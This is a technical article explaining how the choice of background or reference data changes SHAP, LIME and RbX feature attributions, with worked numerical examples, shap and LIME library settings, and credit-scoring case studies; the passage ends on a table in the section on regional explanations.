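As in the moving-company example, a common value gets a smaller attribution than a rare one, even when the model has no interactions. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is $x_1 + x_2$, each feature is either 1 or 2, and the target is $(2,2)$. If 10% of background rows have $x_1 = 2$ and 90% have $x_2 = 2$, the attribution is 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$.

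A new background set also shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every target. If income's attribution falls by 5 points for one applicant, it falls by 5 points for all. The differences between applicants on that feature stay the same, but the attributions' signs and the order of features for a given applicant may change.

Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. Logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment) but not in probability, where the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. An analyst who explains probabilities therefore can't rely on the column averages alone, even for this simple model.

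### Why combinations of values matter when features interact

For the product model, averaging the per-row formula for $x_2$ gives

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(2 + \overline{z_1} - 2\,\overline{z_2} - \overline{z_1z_2}\right),$$

where the bars are averages over the background. The last term depends on which values occur together. Consider two background sets in which each feature is 0 in one row and 2 in the other:

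| Background | Average prediction | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (2, 2) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The average row, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two sets would look identical if compared one column at a time, but they give the second feature SHAP values with opposite signs. Using the average row as the background gives a result that matches neither.

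A common way to lose these combinations is to build a background from each column separately. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss an earlier method by Datta, Sen and Zick that treats the features as independent and combines their separate distributions. They illustrate the effect with the product model, a target of $(1,1)$, and data split evenly between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The average prediction is 0.5 on the real data but 0.25 after the columns are made independent, because half of the artificial rows are $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$. The attributions therefore add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5. A background sample should consist of whole rows, even if the explainer later combines them with the target.

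SHAP fills in all the absent features of a hybrid input from the same background row. This preserves the relationships among the absent features but breaks their relationships with the known features. For example, a hybrid input may combine the target's high income with a background row's loan size, even if only low earners take out loans of that size. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw.

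### Filling in values or conditioning on what is known

The alternative is to define the coalition value as the expected prediction among cases that share the target's known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

This is the *conditional* value. Sundararajan and Najmi describe how to calculate it directly from a table, without hybrid inputs, by keeping only the rows that match the target on every feature in $S$ and averaging their predictions. Filling in absent features from all background rows, whether or not they match, gives the *interventional* value. The name comes from causal inference, but the intervention is on the model's inputs, so an interventional attribution for income does not show what would happen to an applicant's finances, or to her other features, if her income rose.

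Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the two values lead to very different attributions. The model is $f = 100x_1 + x_2$, and the data contain the rows $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in equal numbers. The attributions of $x_2$ for two targets work out as follows:

| Target | Prediction | Interventional attribution of $x_2$ | Conditional attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | −0.67 | +16.1 |
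| (1, 1) | 101 | +0.33 | −7.9 |

Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the prediction. The interventional attribution for $x_2$ also rises by 1, but the conditional attribution falls by 24. It falls because every case in these data with $x_2 = 0$ has $x_1 = 1$, so learning that $x_2 = 0$ raises the expected prediction from 67.3 to 100. The conditional attribution includes what the value of $x_2$ implies about $x_1$, while the interventional attribution measures how the model uses $x_2$. Researchers sometimes describe this as a choice between being true to the data and being true to the model.

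The main argument for interventional values is that a feature the model does not use should get zero. With conditional values, an unused feature gets a non-zero attribution if it is correlated with one the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They warn that a fairness reviewer could wrongly conclude that a model depends on a feature its developers left out. Ward and colleagues report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum also found that giving unused features zero requires interventional values.

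Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If none of the target's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data, which is common for continuous measurements, the only row that matches on any feature is the target itself. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets the whole difference from the average, so averaging over all orderings gives every feature the same attribution whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi counted rows as matches if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the target. They got different attributions from the two thresholds and found no clear way to choose between them. An analyst who uses conditional values therefore still has to choose a reference, and also has to decide which rows are similar enough to the target.

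The main argument for conditional values is that they avoid unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that these values keep the calculation close to the data but require estimating the conditional expectations. Conditional values also match the definition that Lundberg and Lee started from before assuming independence.

An experiment by Ward and colleagues shows why unrealistic inputs are a concern. They trained a tree-based classifier on 600 points with two strongly correlated features. For 20 target points in the middle of one class, interventional SHAP gave the two features nearly equal attributions. They then retrained the classifier with extra points scattered evenly over the whole area, but kept the original 600 as the reference set. With 100 extra points, the first feature's attribution rose to more than twice the second's for some targets, and with 200, to as much as six times.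 Attributions from a method that follows a straight line from reference to target, as integrated gradients does, changed much less.

The classifier learned from the extra points about combinations that were rare among the 600, and the hybrid inputs included those combinations, so they affected the attributions. Ward and colleagues, who had helped develop the straight-line method, present this as a reason to prefer that method, not as support for conditional values. The result can also be read in favour of the interventional attributions, since the model had changed in the regions they sample. But most people who ask why a model made a prediction probably do not want the answer to depend on how the model treats cases that rarely occur.

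Interventional values seem the better default for explaining how a model used someone's data, because they assign zero to features the model doesn't use, and anyone with the model and the background rows can reproduce them. Conditional values suit questions such as how much a feature would reveal to someone who did not know the others. Such questions can matter in a fairness review when the concern is that permitted features act as a proxy for a prohibited one.

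The averaging theorem applies only to interventional values, which the proof by Chen and colleagues relies on. With conditional values, the matching rows change from one coalition to the next. If only one row matches, doubling its weight does not change that coalition's value. Reweighting a table of per-row attributions therefore does not give conditional values for a new population.

The two approaches agree when the features are independent, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove, because knowing one feature then reveals nothing about the others. They can also agree when the features are dependent, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's claim that they differ in all other cases. For example, the two features are dependent in a set of 100 rows with 45 copies each of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and five copies each of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Yet for the product model with target $(1,1)$, both approaches give each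 feature 0.275, because the two features are interchangeable.

### Setting the background in the shap library

The number of background rows largely determines how long an explanation takes. With ten features and all 1,024 coalitions, a background of 100 rows requires 102,400 hybrid inputs for one target, and 1,000 rows require over a million. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 loan cases with 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions. For this reason, the library offers several ways to use fewer rows:

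| What the user supplies | What the explainer averages over | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The full table | Every row | Running time |
| A random subsample | The sampled rows | Sampling noise |
| Cluster centres | Artificial rows, weighted by cluster size | A different distribution from the original data |
| One average row | A single artificial row | Starting level may differ from the average prediction |
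| Nothing (tree models only) | Training counts stored in the trees | No choice of population |

For `KernelExplainer`, which works with any model, SHAP's documentation allows using the whole training set as the background for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference value or a summary made with the library's `kmeans` function. Both of these replace the reference distribution, while a subsample approximates the attributions from the full training set. The documentation recommends `SamplingExplainer` for users who want a large background set.

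The `kmeans` function groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. According to Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans module*, which documents an adaptation of SHAP's function for another library, the function weights each centre in proportion to the number of rows in its group and can round each of the centre's values to the nearest value found in the same column. Rounding prevents impossible values such as 1.4 children, but a centre can still combine values that never occur together. In the product model, summarising $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$ by the single centre $(1,1)$ changes the attributions from $(0.5,-0.5)$ to $(1,0)$. Cluster centres can also make repeated runs agree more closely without bringing them closer to the full-data explanation.

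Users can also get a subsample without asking for one. `shap.maskers.Independent`, which fills in absent features from a table, has a default limit of 100 rows. According to SHAP's documentation, it samples from any larger table unless the user raises `max_samples`. A user who passes 50,000 rows may therefore get an explanation based on only 100 of them.

Since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, the library logs a message when it subsamples the background, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Python hides this message by default because its level is "INFO". In *improve transparency concerning background samples*, the maintainer CloseChoice (2024) had proposed a more visible warning, but a reviewer objected that subsampling probably happens in most runs. In the same discussion, a user reported that the tree explainer always reduced the background to 100 rows, and CloseChoice replied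 that it should not. The safest check is to count the rows in the tree explainer's `data` attribute after creating the explainer.

A separate default setting in `KernelExplainer` can look like an effect of the background set. Since version 0.47, the explainer has by default selected ten features for each explanation and given the rest a SHAP value of zero. In a model with 30 features, a new background set can change which 20 get zero. Setting `l1_reg` to `num_features(30)` keeps all 30 in the calculation.

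### Tree models without a background set

`TreeExplainer` handles models built from decision trees. According to SHAP's documentation, its default setting, `auto`, uses the interventional method if the user supplies a background set, for which the documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows. Without a background set, it uses `tree_path_dependent`, which relies on the number of training rows that went down each branch. Leaving out the background set therefore changes both the reference population and the way the explainer treats absent features.

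The output scale can change as well, because only the interventional method can give explanations in probabilities. For a two-class XGBoost model, the default output is in log-odds, so an attribution of +0.08 does not mean eight percentage points.

The path-dependent method works down each tree. When a split uses a known feature, it follows the target's branch. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights the results by the share of training rows that took each one. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Scott Lundberg, SHAP's co-creator, told them by email that this assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". That distribution can differ from the features' actual distribution.

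The 100 rows from the earlier example show how much this can matter. Suppose a tree represents the product model by splitting first on $x_1$ and then, where $x_1 = 1$, on $x_2$. For the target $(1,1)$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.45, so the attributions must add up to 0.55.

| Method | Value with only $x_1$ known | Value with only $x_2$ known | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
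|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Path-dependent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.075 |

When only $x_1$ is known, the path-dependent method follows the branch where $x_1 = 1$. In that branch, 45 of the 50 training rows have $x_2 = 1$, so the method gives 0.9, the conditional value. When only $x_2$ is known, the method averages over the two branches of $x_1$ before it reaches the split on $x_2$, so it gives 0.5, the interventional value. A tree that split on $x_2$ first would make the same predictions but swap the two attributions.

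Large ensembles contain trees with different orders of splits, which may even out some of this effect, but this isn't guaranteed. The path-dependent method is fast and has no sampling noise from the background, so its results are the same on every run. But its only reference is the training data, so it can't compare a rejected applicant with approved ones. For that comparison, the user has to pass the approved applicants as a background set.

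## How the sampling region changes LIME explanations

LIME also needs a reference set, which is a table of rows. It uses the table to decide where to draw artificial points, rather than copying the rows' values into the target point, and its attributions describe how the model behaves in the region where it draws those points. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this table need not be the model's training data, so an analyst can use a table of approved applicants, for example.

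### From the reference set to the coefficients

With its default settings, LIME's Python package explains a prediction from numerical features in five steps:

1. It splits each feature's values in the reference set into quartiles, which are four bins with about the same number of rows, and records the mean and spread within each bin.
2. It draws 5,000 artificial points. For each feature, it picks a bin at random, then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and spread, cut off at the bin's edges.
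3. It runs the model on every point.
4. It recodes each feature as 1 if the point is in the same bin as the target and 0 otherwise, and gives more weight to points that share more bins with the target.
5. It selects up to ten features and fits a linear model to the predictions by ridge regression, which slightly penalises large coefficients. The coefficients are the attributions.

The *kernel width* $w$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A point with $m$ features outside the target's bins has weight $\exp(-m/2w^2)$. According to LIME's documentation, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. With this default, a point that shares no bin with the target has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. So although LIME is meant to give local explanations, its default explanation draws on the whole range of the reference set.

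LIME draws each feature separately. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two features can therefore be strongly correlated in the reference set but uncorrelated in the artificial points. As a result, these points can be unrealistic, like SHAP's hybrid inputs.

Two settings change the region. With `discretize_continuous=False`, LIME draws each feature from a normal distribution with the reference set's mean and spread instead of using bins. Adding `sample_around_instance=True` centres that distribution on the target instead of the mean. In the source code, of which *lime tabular* is a public copy, the second setting has no effect while the bins are on, and the user gets no warning.

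### Contrasts with bins, slopes without them

The bins also change what a coefficient means. For an additive model, the coefficient of a binned feature is its average contribution in the target's bin minus its average contribution in the other three bins. Suppose the credit score rises by 2 points per thousand of income, and the applicant earns 50 thousand. If the bins come from all applicants, the incomes that LIME draws from them might average 20, 35, 45 and 60 thousand, with her in the third bin. The other three average 38.3, so income gets $2 \times (45 - 38.3) = +13.3$. If the bins come from approved applicants only, the averages might be 40, 55, 65 and 80 thousand, with her in the second bin. Income then gets $2 \times (55 - 61.7) = -13.3$.

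The sign reverses, as it did in SHAP. You would not discover this by changing the kernel width, because the width has no effect on a binned coefficient in an additive model.

Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that the explanation depends only on which bins the target's feature values fall into. Two applicants in the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation, but a small raise that moves one of them into the next income bin can change her explanation considerably.

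Without bins, the coefficients estimate slopes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, for a linear model, they approach the true coefficients as the number of points grows. The reference set still affects the units, because the package divides each feature by its standard deviation in the reference set before fitting. An income slope of 2 per thousand appears as 30 if the standard deviation of income is 15 thousand, and as 20 if it is 10 thousand. Changing the reference set can therefore change the order of the features even when the model is linear.

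### A curved model with an exact answer

For a model that is not linear, the slope itself depends on the region. Take $f(x) = x^2$ with the target $x = 1$, where the true slope is 2. LIME draws points from a normal distribution with mean $c$ and standard deviation 1, without bins, and weights them by $\exp(-(x-1)^2/2h^2)$, where $h$ is the kernel width. Multiplying the two bell curves gives another bell curve, which shows where the weighted points lie. Its mean is

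$$m = \frac{1 + c\,h^2}{1 + h^2}.$$

When the weighted points follow a normal distribution, the best-fitting line has the model's average slope over them. The slope of $x^2$ at any point is $2x$, so without a ridge penalty and with unlimited points, LIME's coefficient is

$$2m = \frac{2(1 + c\,h^2)}{1 + h^2}.$$

| Kernel width $h$ | Reference mean $c = -1$ | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.76 | 1.88 | 2 |
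| 0.75 (default for one feature) | 0.56 | 1.28 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.20 | 0.40 | 2 |

At the default width, moving the reference mean $c$ from 0 to −1 cuts the coefficient from 1.28 to 0.56, although the model and the target are the same. With $c = -1$, the coefficient is zero at width 1, so the only feature in the model appears to have no effect. At width 2, the coefficient is negative. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves a similar result for a simplified version of LIME that uses bins, in which changing one parameter can make important features disappear from the explanation.

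Sampling around the target (last column) gives the correct slope for $x^2$ because that slope changes at a constant rate, so the errors on the two sides of the target cancel. They do not cancel for $x^3$. Its slope at 1 is 3, but at the default width, sampling around the target gives 4.08 when the reference set has a standard deviation of 1 and 7.32 when the standard deviation is 2 (both in the feature's original units). Sampling around the target removes the dependence on the reference mean but not on the standard deviation.

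### What more samples can and cannot fix

Because LIME draws its points at random, two runs with different random seeds give different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with enough points the coefficients settle at fixed values, and they advise using as many points as possible. But those values depend on the bins and the kernel width.

In the $x^2$ example with $c = 0$, the default 5,000 points give a standard error of about 0.02, so most runs would produce a coefficient between 1.25 and 1.31. With 100 times as many points, this range would be a tenth as wide but still centered near 1.28. Adding more points would never move the coefficient to 2, or to the 0.56 that the other reference set gives. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* suggests using a larger sample as a robustness check. This is a good test for random variation, but it cannot detect dependence on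 the region.

Changing the width usually reduces one problem and worsens the other. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, trained a random forest on simulated data with a wave-shaped relationship and explained a point where the curve has a slope of about −4.5. A width of 0.08 recovered this slope, while a width of 2 gave +0.64 on average. In another simulation, one feature had a slope of 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. Widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the slope on the target's side of the threshold. Larger widths gave coefficients closer to the average of the two slopes, and widths below 0.1 gave coefficients that varied widely over 100 repeated fits.

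Kopper recommends the smallest width that gives stable coefficients. This is a reasonable rule for estimating a slope, but the right width varied from case to case, and with real data there is no true slope to compare with. How well LIME's linear model fits is not a reliable guide either, because a very small width can give an excellent fit when the model is fitting little more than the target itself.

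### Explanations that ignore the distance to a boundary

SHAP can also reflect the model's behaviour far from the target. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a model that returns $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. The target has $x_2 = 2$, and the reference values follow a standard normal distribution. Because $x_1$ affects the prediction only through its sign, a small change in $x_1$ alters the prediction only near zero. Yet the SHAP attribution of $x_1$ is 3.75 whether $x_1$ is 0.01 or 3, and −3.75 whenever $x_1$ is not positive. Default LIME's attribution of $x_1$ is also constant on each side of zero.

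This is correct as a comparison with the population, because half of the reference rows are on the other side of the boundary wherever the target is. It would mislead someone who wants to know whether a slightly different $x_1$ would have changed the result.

Their alternative, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives more weight to background rows that resemble the target. The coalition value becomes a weighted average,

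$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_k w_k(S)\, f\left(x_S, z^{(k)}_{N\setminus S}\right)}{\sum_k w_k(S)}, \qquad w_k(S) = \exp\left(-\frac{D_k(S)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D_k(S)$ is the distance between the target and row $k$ on the absent features, and $\sigma$ is the width. A very large $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, all the attributions do too, because the target is then compared only with near-copies of itself. The weights depend on which features are absent, so an analyst cannot calculate Neighbourhood SHAP by reweighting saved per-row attributions. But the hybrid inputs stay the same for every $\sigma$, so trying another width requires no new model runs.

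In one Neighbourhood SHAP example, a model predicts daily bicycle rentals for an unusually warm day, with a temperature of 0.82 on a scale where the median is 0.50. Temperature has a positive attribution in ordinary SHAP but a negative one in Neighbourhood SHAP with a small width. The correlation between temperature and rentals also changes sign, from +0.47 overall to −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this one. The second correlation is weak, so it is better evidence that warmth stops increasing rentals on hot days than that it reduces them. In a model of Boston house prices, the attribution for the share of lower-status residents also changes sign, and the share's correlation with price is −0.76 overall but +0.15 among similar areas.

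A smaller neighbourhood also makes the hybrid inputs more realistic. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell hybrid inputs from real rows, and the classifiers did much worse when the background rows came from near the target. But few rows carry much weight when $\sigma$ is small, and distance is less informative when there are many features. One rule they suggest is to choose $\sigma$ so that the closest 25% of rows get no more than 75% of the weight.

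Fitting a straight line close to the target is not always a safe alternative. In the boundary example, $x_2$ lowers the prediction when $x_1$ is between −0.4 and 0, but such a fit gave $x_2$ a clearly positive attribution there because some of the points it used were on the other side of the boundary.

### Reference colours in images

For images, LIME divides the picture into segments, removes random combinations of them and fits its linear model to the resulting predictions. The removed segments have to be filled with something, so the sampling region depends on a reference image. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) compared six fillings: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the segment's own average colour, which is LIME's default. It measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. When each list contains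 only the most important segment, the index is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The average stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples, so fewer than 70% of the comparisons agreed on the top segment.

Some of this disagreement may be random variation. At the default image width of 0.25, Tan and colleagues changed only the random seed, and the index for the top 20 segments was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. The cause was that the sampled pictures get tiny weights. A picture with one of its 20 segments removed has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a picture with half of them removed has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. With weights this small, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

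This instability may be smaller in ordinary use. Tan and colleagues used the width of 0.25 with Euclidean distance, but LIME's documentation lists cosine distance as the default for images. With cosine distance, their formula gives a weight of about 0.25 to a picture with half its segments removed. The problem does not arise with the default settings for tables, where no weight is below 0.41.

### Which LIME variants change the region

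*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 40 variants of LIME and groups them by the problem they address. Its "stability" category covers changes in the input, the model and the random draws, so a variant in that category may or may not address the choice of sampling region. *ABLE* (2025) fits its local model to pairs of points near the decision boundary. Its definition of stability also covers small input changes and new sampling seeds, but not a new reference set.

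Among the newer variants, *Green LIME* (2025) replaces random draws with points chosen by the statistical theory of experimental design. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *CHILLI*, draw artificial points between the target and nearby training rows, which keeps values within realistic bounds. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a more flexible one. The table compares these with some of the older variants that Knab and colleagues and Tan and colleagues describe:

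| Variant | What it changes | Which problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Uses a statistical test to decide how many points to draw | Random variation |
| GLIME-Binomial | Draws points in proportion to their LIME weights | Random variation |
| *Green LIME* | Chooses points by design instead of at random | Random variation |
| OptiLIME | Chooses the kernel width automatically | Both |
| DLIME | Uses real rows from the target's cluster | Both |
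| GLIME-Gauss | Draws points around the target, with no reference image | Both |
| CHILLI | Draws points between the target and nearby rows | The region |
| Neural decision trees | Replaces the linear model | Neither directly |

GLIME-Binomial converges to the same explanation as LIME but needs fewer samples, giving stable explanations with 200 to 400. Its explanations therefore depend on the sampling region as LIME's do.

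The variants that change the sampling region still depend on a choice made by the user or a rule. GLIME-Gauss needs a sampling width, and the clusters in DLIME depend on the reference set. DLIME has no random draws, so it gives the same explanation on every run and would get a perfect score on any test that changes only the seed. But Tan and colleagues warn that its linear model may not be a good local approximation.

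There is little evidence to guide the choice between LIME variants. Knab and colleagues found public code for only half of them, and many papers compared a new variant only with standard LIME. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the sampling distribution and the kernel width among LIME's main limitations.

### Plotting the coefficients over widths and reference sets

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting attributions over a range of widths, and Kopper does the same with LIME coefficients. Adding a second reference set to the plot makes it a check of the whole region. For one target point, a practical check can run LIME at five widths, from a quarter to four times the default, with each defensible reference set and ten random seeds. Each feature then has its own plot, with width on the horizontal axis, one line per reference set, and a band around each line showing the spread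 between seeds.

Three settings can distort the comparison:

- **Feature selection.** Setting `feature_selection='none'` keeps every feature in the fit, so that none drops out merely because another one took its place.
- **Units.** Without bins, dividing each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation in the reference set puts all the lines in the same units.
- **Bins.** With bins, the analyst should record which bin the target falls into for each reference set, because "income between 40 and 52 thousand" and "income between 48 and 60 thousand" are different features.

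A wide band means the coefficient is noisy at that width, and a larger `num_samples` should narrow it. If the bands are narrow, a sloping line means the coefficient depends on the width, and separate lines mean it depends on the reference set. For the $x^2$ model, the lines for $c = 0$ and $c = -1$ would both start just below 2 and move apart as the width grows, with the $c = -1$ line crossing zero at a width of 1. For the binned credit score, the lines would be flat but on opposite sides of zero, so the check has to vary the reference set as well as the width.

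Changing LIME's seed redraws only its artificial points. The reference rows are often a sample too, and another sample would give slightly different means, spreads and bin edges. A redraw check for LIME therefore has to draw new reference rows as well as change the seed.

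## How context points change region-based explanations

RbX, the region-based method of Lemhadri and colleagues, uses its context points to find where the model's prediction is no longer close to its prediction for the target. If the context points leave out part of the data, RbX does not search there, and a feature that matters can appear unimportant.

### From context points to distances

RbX explains a prediction in six steps:

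1. The user chooses which predictions count as close to the target's. If the prediction is 13, the close range might be 10 to 20. For a yes-or-no decision, it can be every prediction on the target's side of the threshold.
2. RbX divides each feature by its standard deviation among the context points, runs the model on those points and keeps only the *far points*, whose predictions fall outside the close range.
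3. It pulls each far point back along a straight line towards the target until the point sits on the boundary of the close range.
4. It takes the boundary point nearest to the target, estimates the slope of the prediction there, and makes a flat cut through the point at right angles to the slope. It keeps the half-space on the target's side and discards every boundary point that is on or beyond the cut.
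5. It repeats step 4 with the remaining boundary points until none are left, or until it reaches a maximum number of cuts. The half-spaces together define a polytope, a region with flat sides.
6. For each feature, it measures how far the target could move up or down, with the other features fixed, before leaving the polytope. The shorter of these is the feature's *escape distance*.

A feature with a short escape distance is important, and one with an infinite escape distance has no importance. A feature that the model does not use always has an infinite distance, because the slope in its direction is zero at every cut.

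Lemhadri and colleagues illustrate the method with the product model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, the target $(0,0)$, and a close range from −0.5 to 0.5. They drew 500 context points from a standard normal distribution, so the points surround the target.

In the quadrant where both features are positive, step 3 moves the far points onto the curve $x_1x_2 = 0.5$. The point on this curve nearest to the target is $(\sqrt{0.5}, \sqrt{0.5})$, or about $(0.71, 0.71)$. The slope there is the same for both features, so the cut is the line

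$$x_1 + x_2 = \sqrt{2}.$$

The rest of the curve lies beyond this line, so one cut covers all the boundary points in the quadrant. Each of the other three quadrants also needs one cut. The four cuts form a diamond whose corners are $\sqrt{2}$ from the target, and both features have an escape distance of about 1.4.

Moving $x_1$ alone by 1.4 would not change the prediction, because $1.4 \times 0$ is still 0. The true close region extends forever along both axes, but the diamond cuts it off because predictions change quickly just beside the axes. Lemhadri and colleagues count this as a strength, since a method that moves one feature at a time would find neither feature important. But it means that an escape distance can be used to measure a feature's importance, not to decide how far to change the feature.

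### What happens when context points are missing

Suppose that all the context points lie in the quadrant where both features are positive. RbX makes the cut $x_1 + x_2 = \sqrt{2}$ and then has no boundary points left. The polytope is everything on the target's side of that line:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{x : x_1 + x_2 \le \sqrt{2}\}.$$

Raising either feature by 1.4 moves the point out of this region, but lowering one never does, so the distance to the boundary is infinite in both negative directions. Yet the model behaves the same way when both features are negative, since $(-1)\times(-1)$ is also 1.

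The escape distance is the shorter of the two distances, so it is still 1.4 for both features. Someone who reads only the scores would not notice that three quadrants are missing. The paper adds a sign to each score to show its direction, but its formula and its credit example use opposite signs. It is therefore safer to report the upward and downward distances separately.

Adding one context point at $(-1,-1)$ reduces the negative distances from infinity to about 1.4. Adding a second copy of that point changes almost nothing, whereas in SHAP a second copy of a background row counts as much as the first. RbX therefore depends more on whether the context points include a kind of case than on how common that kind is.

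The number of copies still has some effect, through the standard deviations. RbX ranks features by dividing each escape distance by the feature's standard deviation among the context points. Suppose a credit score adds 2 points for every thousand of income and 3 points for every year of credit history. An applicant is 30 points short of passing, and the close range is every failing score. She would leave it with 15 thousand more income or 10 more years of history. Because the model is linear, RbX finds these two distances from any context set that contains a passing case, but the ranking depends on which set it is:

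| Context points | Standard deviation of income | Standard deviation of history | Scaled distance, income | Scaled distance, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 15 thousand | 5 years | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Approved applicants only | 10 thousand | 8 years | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Rejected applicants only | any | any | infinite | infinite |

Income ranks first when the context points include all applicants, and credit history ranks first when they include only approved applicants. When they include only rejected applicants, every context point is inside the close range, so RbX makes no cuts. Both features then appear unimportant, even though the score depends only on them.

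An infinite distance can come from the context points or the model, and the output looks the same either way. An analyst can rule out the extreme case by counting the far points before reading the scores.

For a nonlinear model, the spread of the context points can also change the distances in their original units, because RbX scales the features before finding the nearest boundary point. In the product model, if the context points lie on all sides of the target and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 for the two features, the escape distances are about 2.8 and 0.7, instead of 1.4 each.

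### The credit example

Lemhadri and colleagues compared RbX with SHAP and LIME on data about 2,502 people with home equity credit lines. They trained a small decision tree to predict the probability that a borrower would never be more than 90 days late in the first two years. The tree used six of the 23 available features. The target was a randomly chosen person with a predicted probability of 0.191, the close range was every prediction below 0.5, and the context points were all 1,751 training rows.

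RbX made six cuts and gave two features finite escape distances. The distance was 2.5 for an external risk score, which was 61 for this person, and 0.58 for the number of months since the last credit inquiry, which was 0. According to Lemhadri and colleagues, raising both features by these amounts would change the classification to good. No change to a single feature could do so.

SHAP's explanation depended on the baseline. The researchers tried two baseline rows from the same leaf of the tree, which means that both rows had the same prediction:

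| Feature | SHAP, first baseline | SHAP, second baseline |
|---|---|---|
| External risk score | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Months since last inquiry | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Months since oldest account opened | 0 | −0.08 |
| Total | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The explanations have the same total, but the age of the oldest account matters in only one of them. This is because the hybrid inputs contain feature values from the baselines, so baselines with equal predictions can still produce different explanations.

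Without bins, LIME gave some weight to all six features in the tree, but in 46 of 1,000 runs it ranked an unused feature above a used one. RbX cannot make this mistake, but it gave infinite distances to four features that the tree does use. That is defensible when explaining what would move this person across the threshold, but those features may still affect the predicted probability on this person's side of it.

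The researchers then replaced the tree with a larger model, an ensemble of boosted trees, which shows how much the scaling matters:

| Feature | Escape distance | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts ever 60 days late or worse | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| Months since last inquiry | 1.72 | 0.40 |
| External risk score | 4.95 | 0.64 |
| Months since last late payment | 8.2 | 0.39 |
| Average age of accounts, in months | 11.5 | 0.43 |
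| Months since oldest account opened | 15.7 | 0.17 |

The number of late accounts has the shortest distance in its own units but the longest after scaling. The age of the oldest account has the longest distance in months but the shortest after scaling, because it varies so widely among the context points. Some scaled distances are nearly tied. If the standard deviation of the months since the last inquiry were 5% larger, that feature would move from third shortest to second.

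RbX does not need a single baseline, but Lemhadri and colleagues did not test how much its escape distances depend on the context points. They changed SHAP's baseline and ran LIME 1,000 times, but ran RbX with only one set of context points for each model.

Their simulations do not fill this gap. RbX found every locally relevant feature in three of four simulated settings and had the highest recall of the methods compared in all four. But it used 1,000 context points, while SHAP used a single baseline row at the origin, so part of RbX's advantage may come from its larger reference set.

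### Explaining each case within its own region

Other methods divide the whole input space into regions and explain each target using only the data from its region, so an algorithm in effect chooses the reference set.

Different explainers often disagree about the same model. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) show that three common methods differ only in how they treat interactions between features. Partial dependence ignores interactions, SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved, and permutation importance counts it in full for each of them. All three agree when the model is additive.

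FD-Trees grows a decision tree, choosing the splits that make the model most nearly additive within each part of the data. It then explains a target using only the background rows in the same part as the target.

In their first example, five features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model returns $x_0$ if $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2$ otherwise. FD-Trees split the data at $x_1 = 0.02$, close to the true switch at 0. Take a target with $x_0 = 0.6$, $x_2 = -0.4$ and a small positive $x_1$, so that the prediction is 0.6. Its SHAP values work out as follows:

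| Background rows | Attribution of $x_0$ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Rows with $x_1 > 0.02$ | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows with $x_1 \le 0.02$ | about 0.30 | about 0.50 | about −0.20 |

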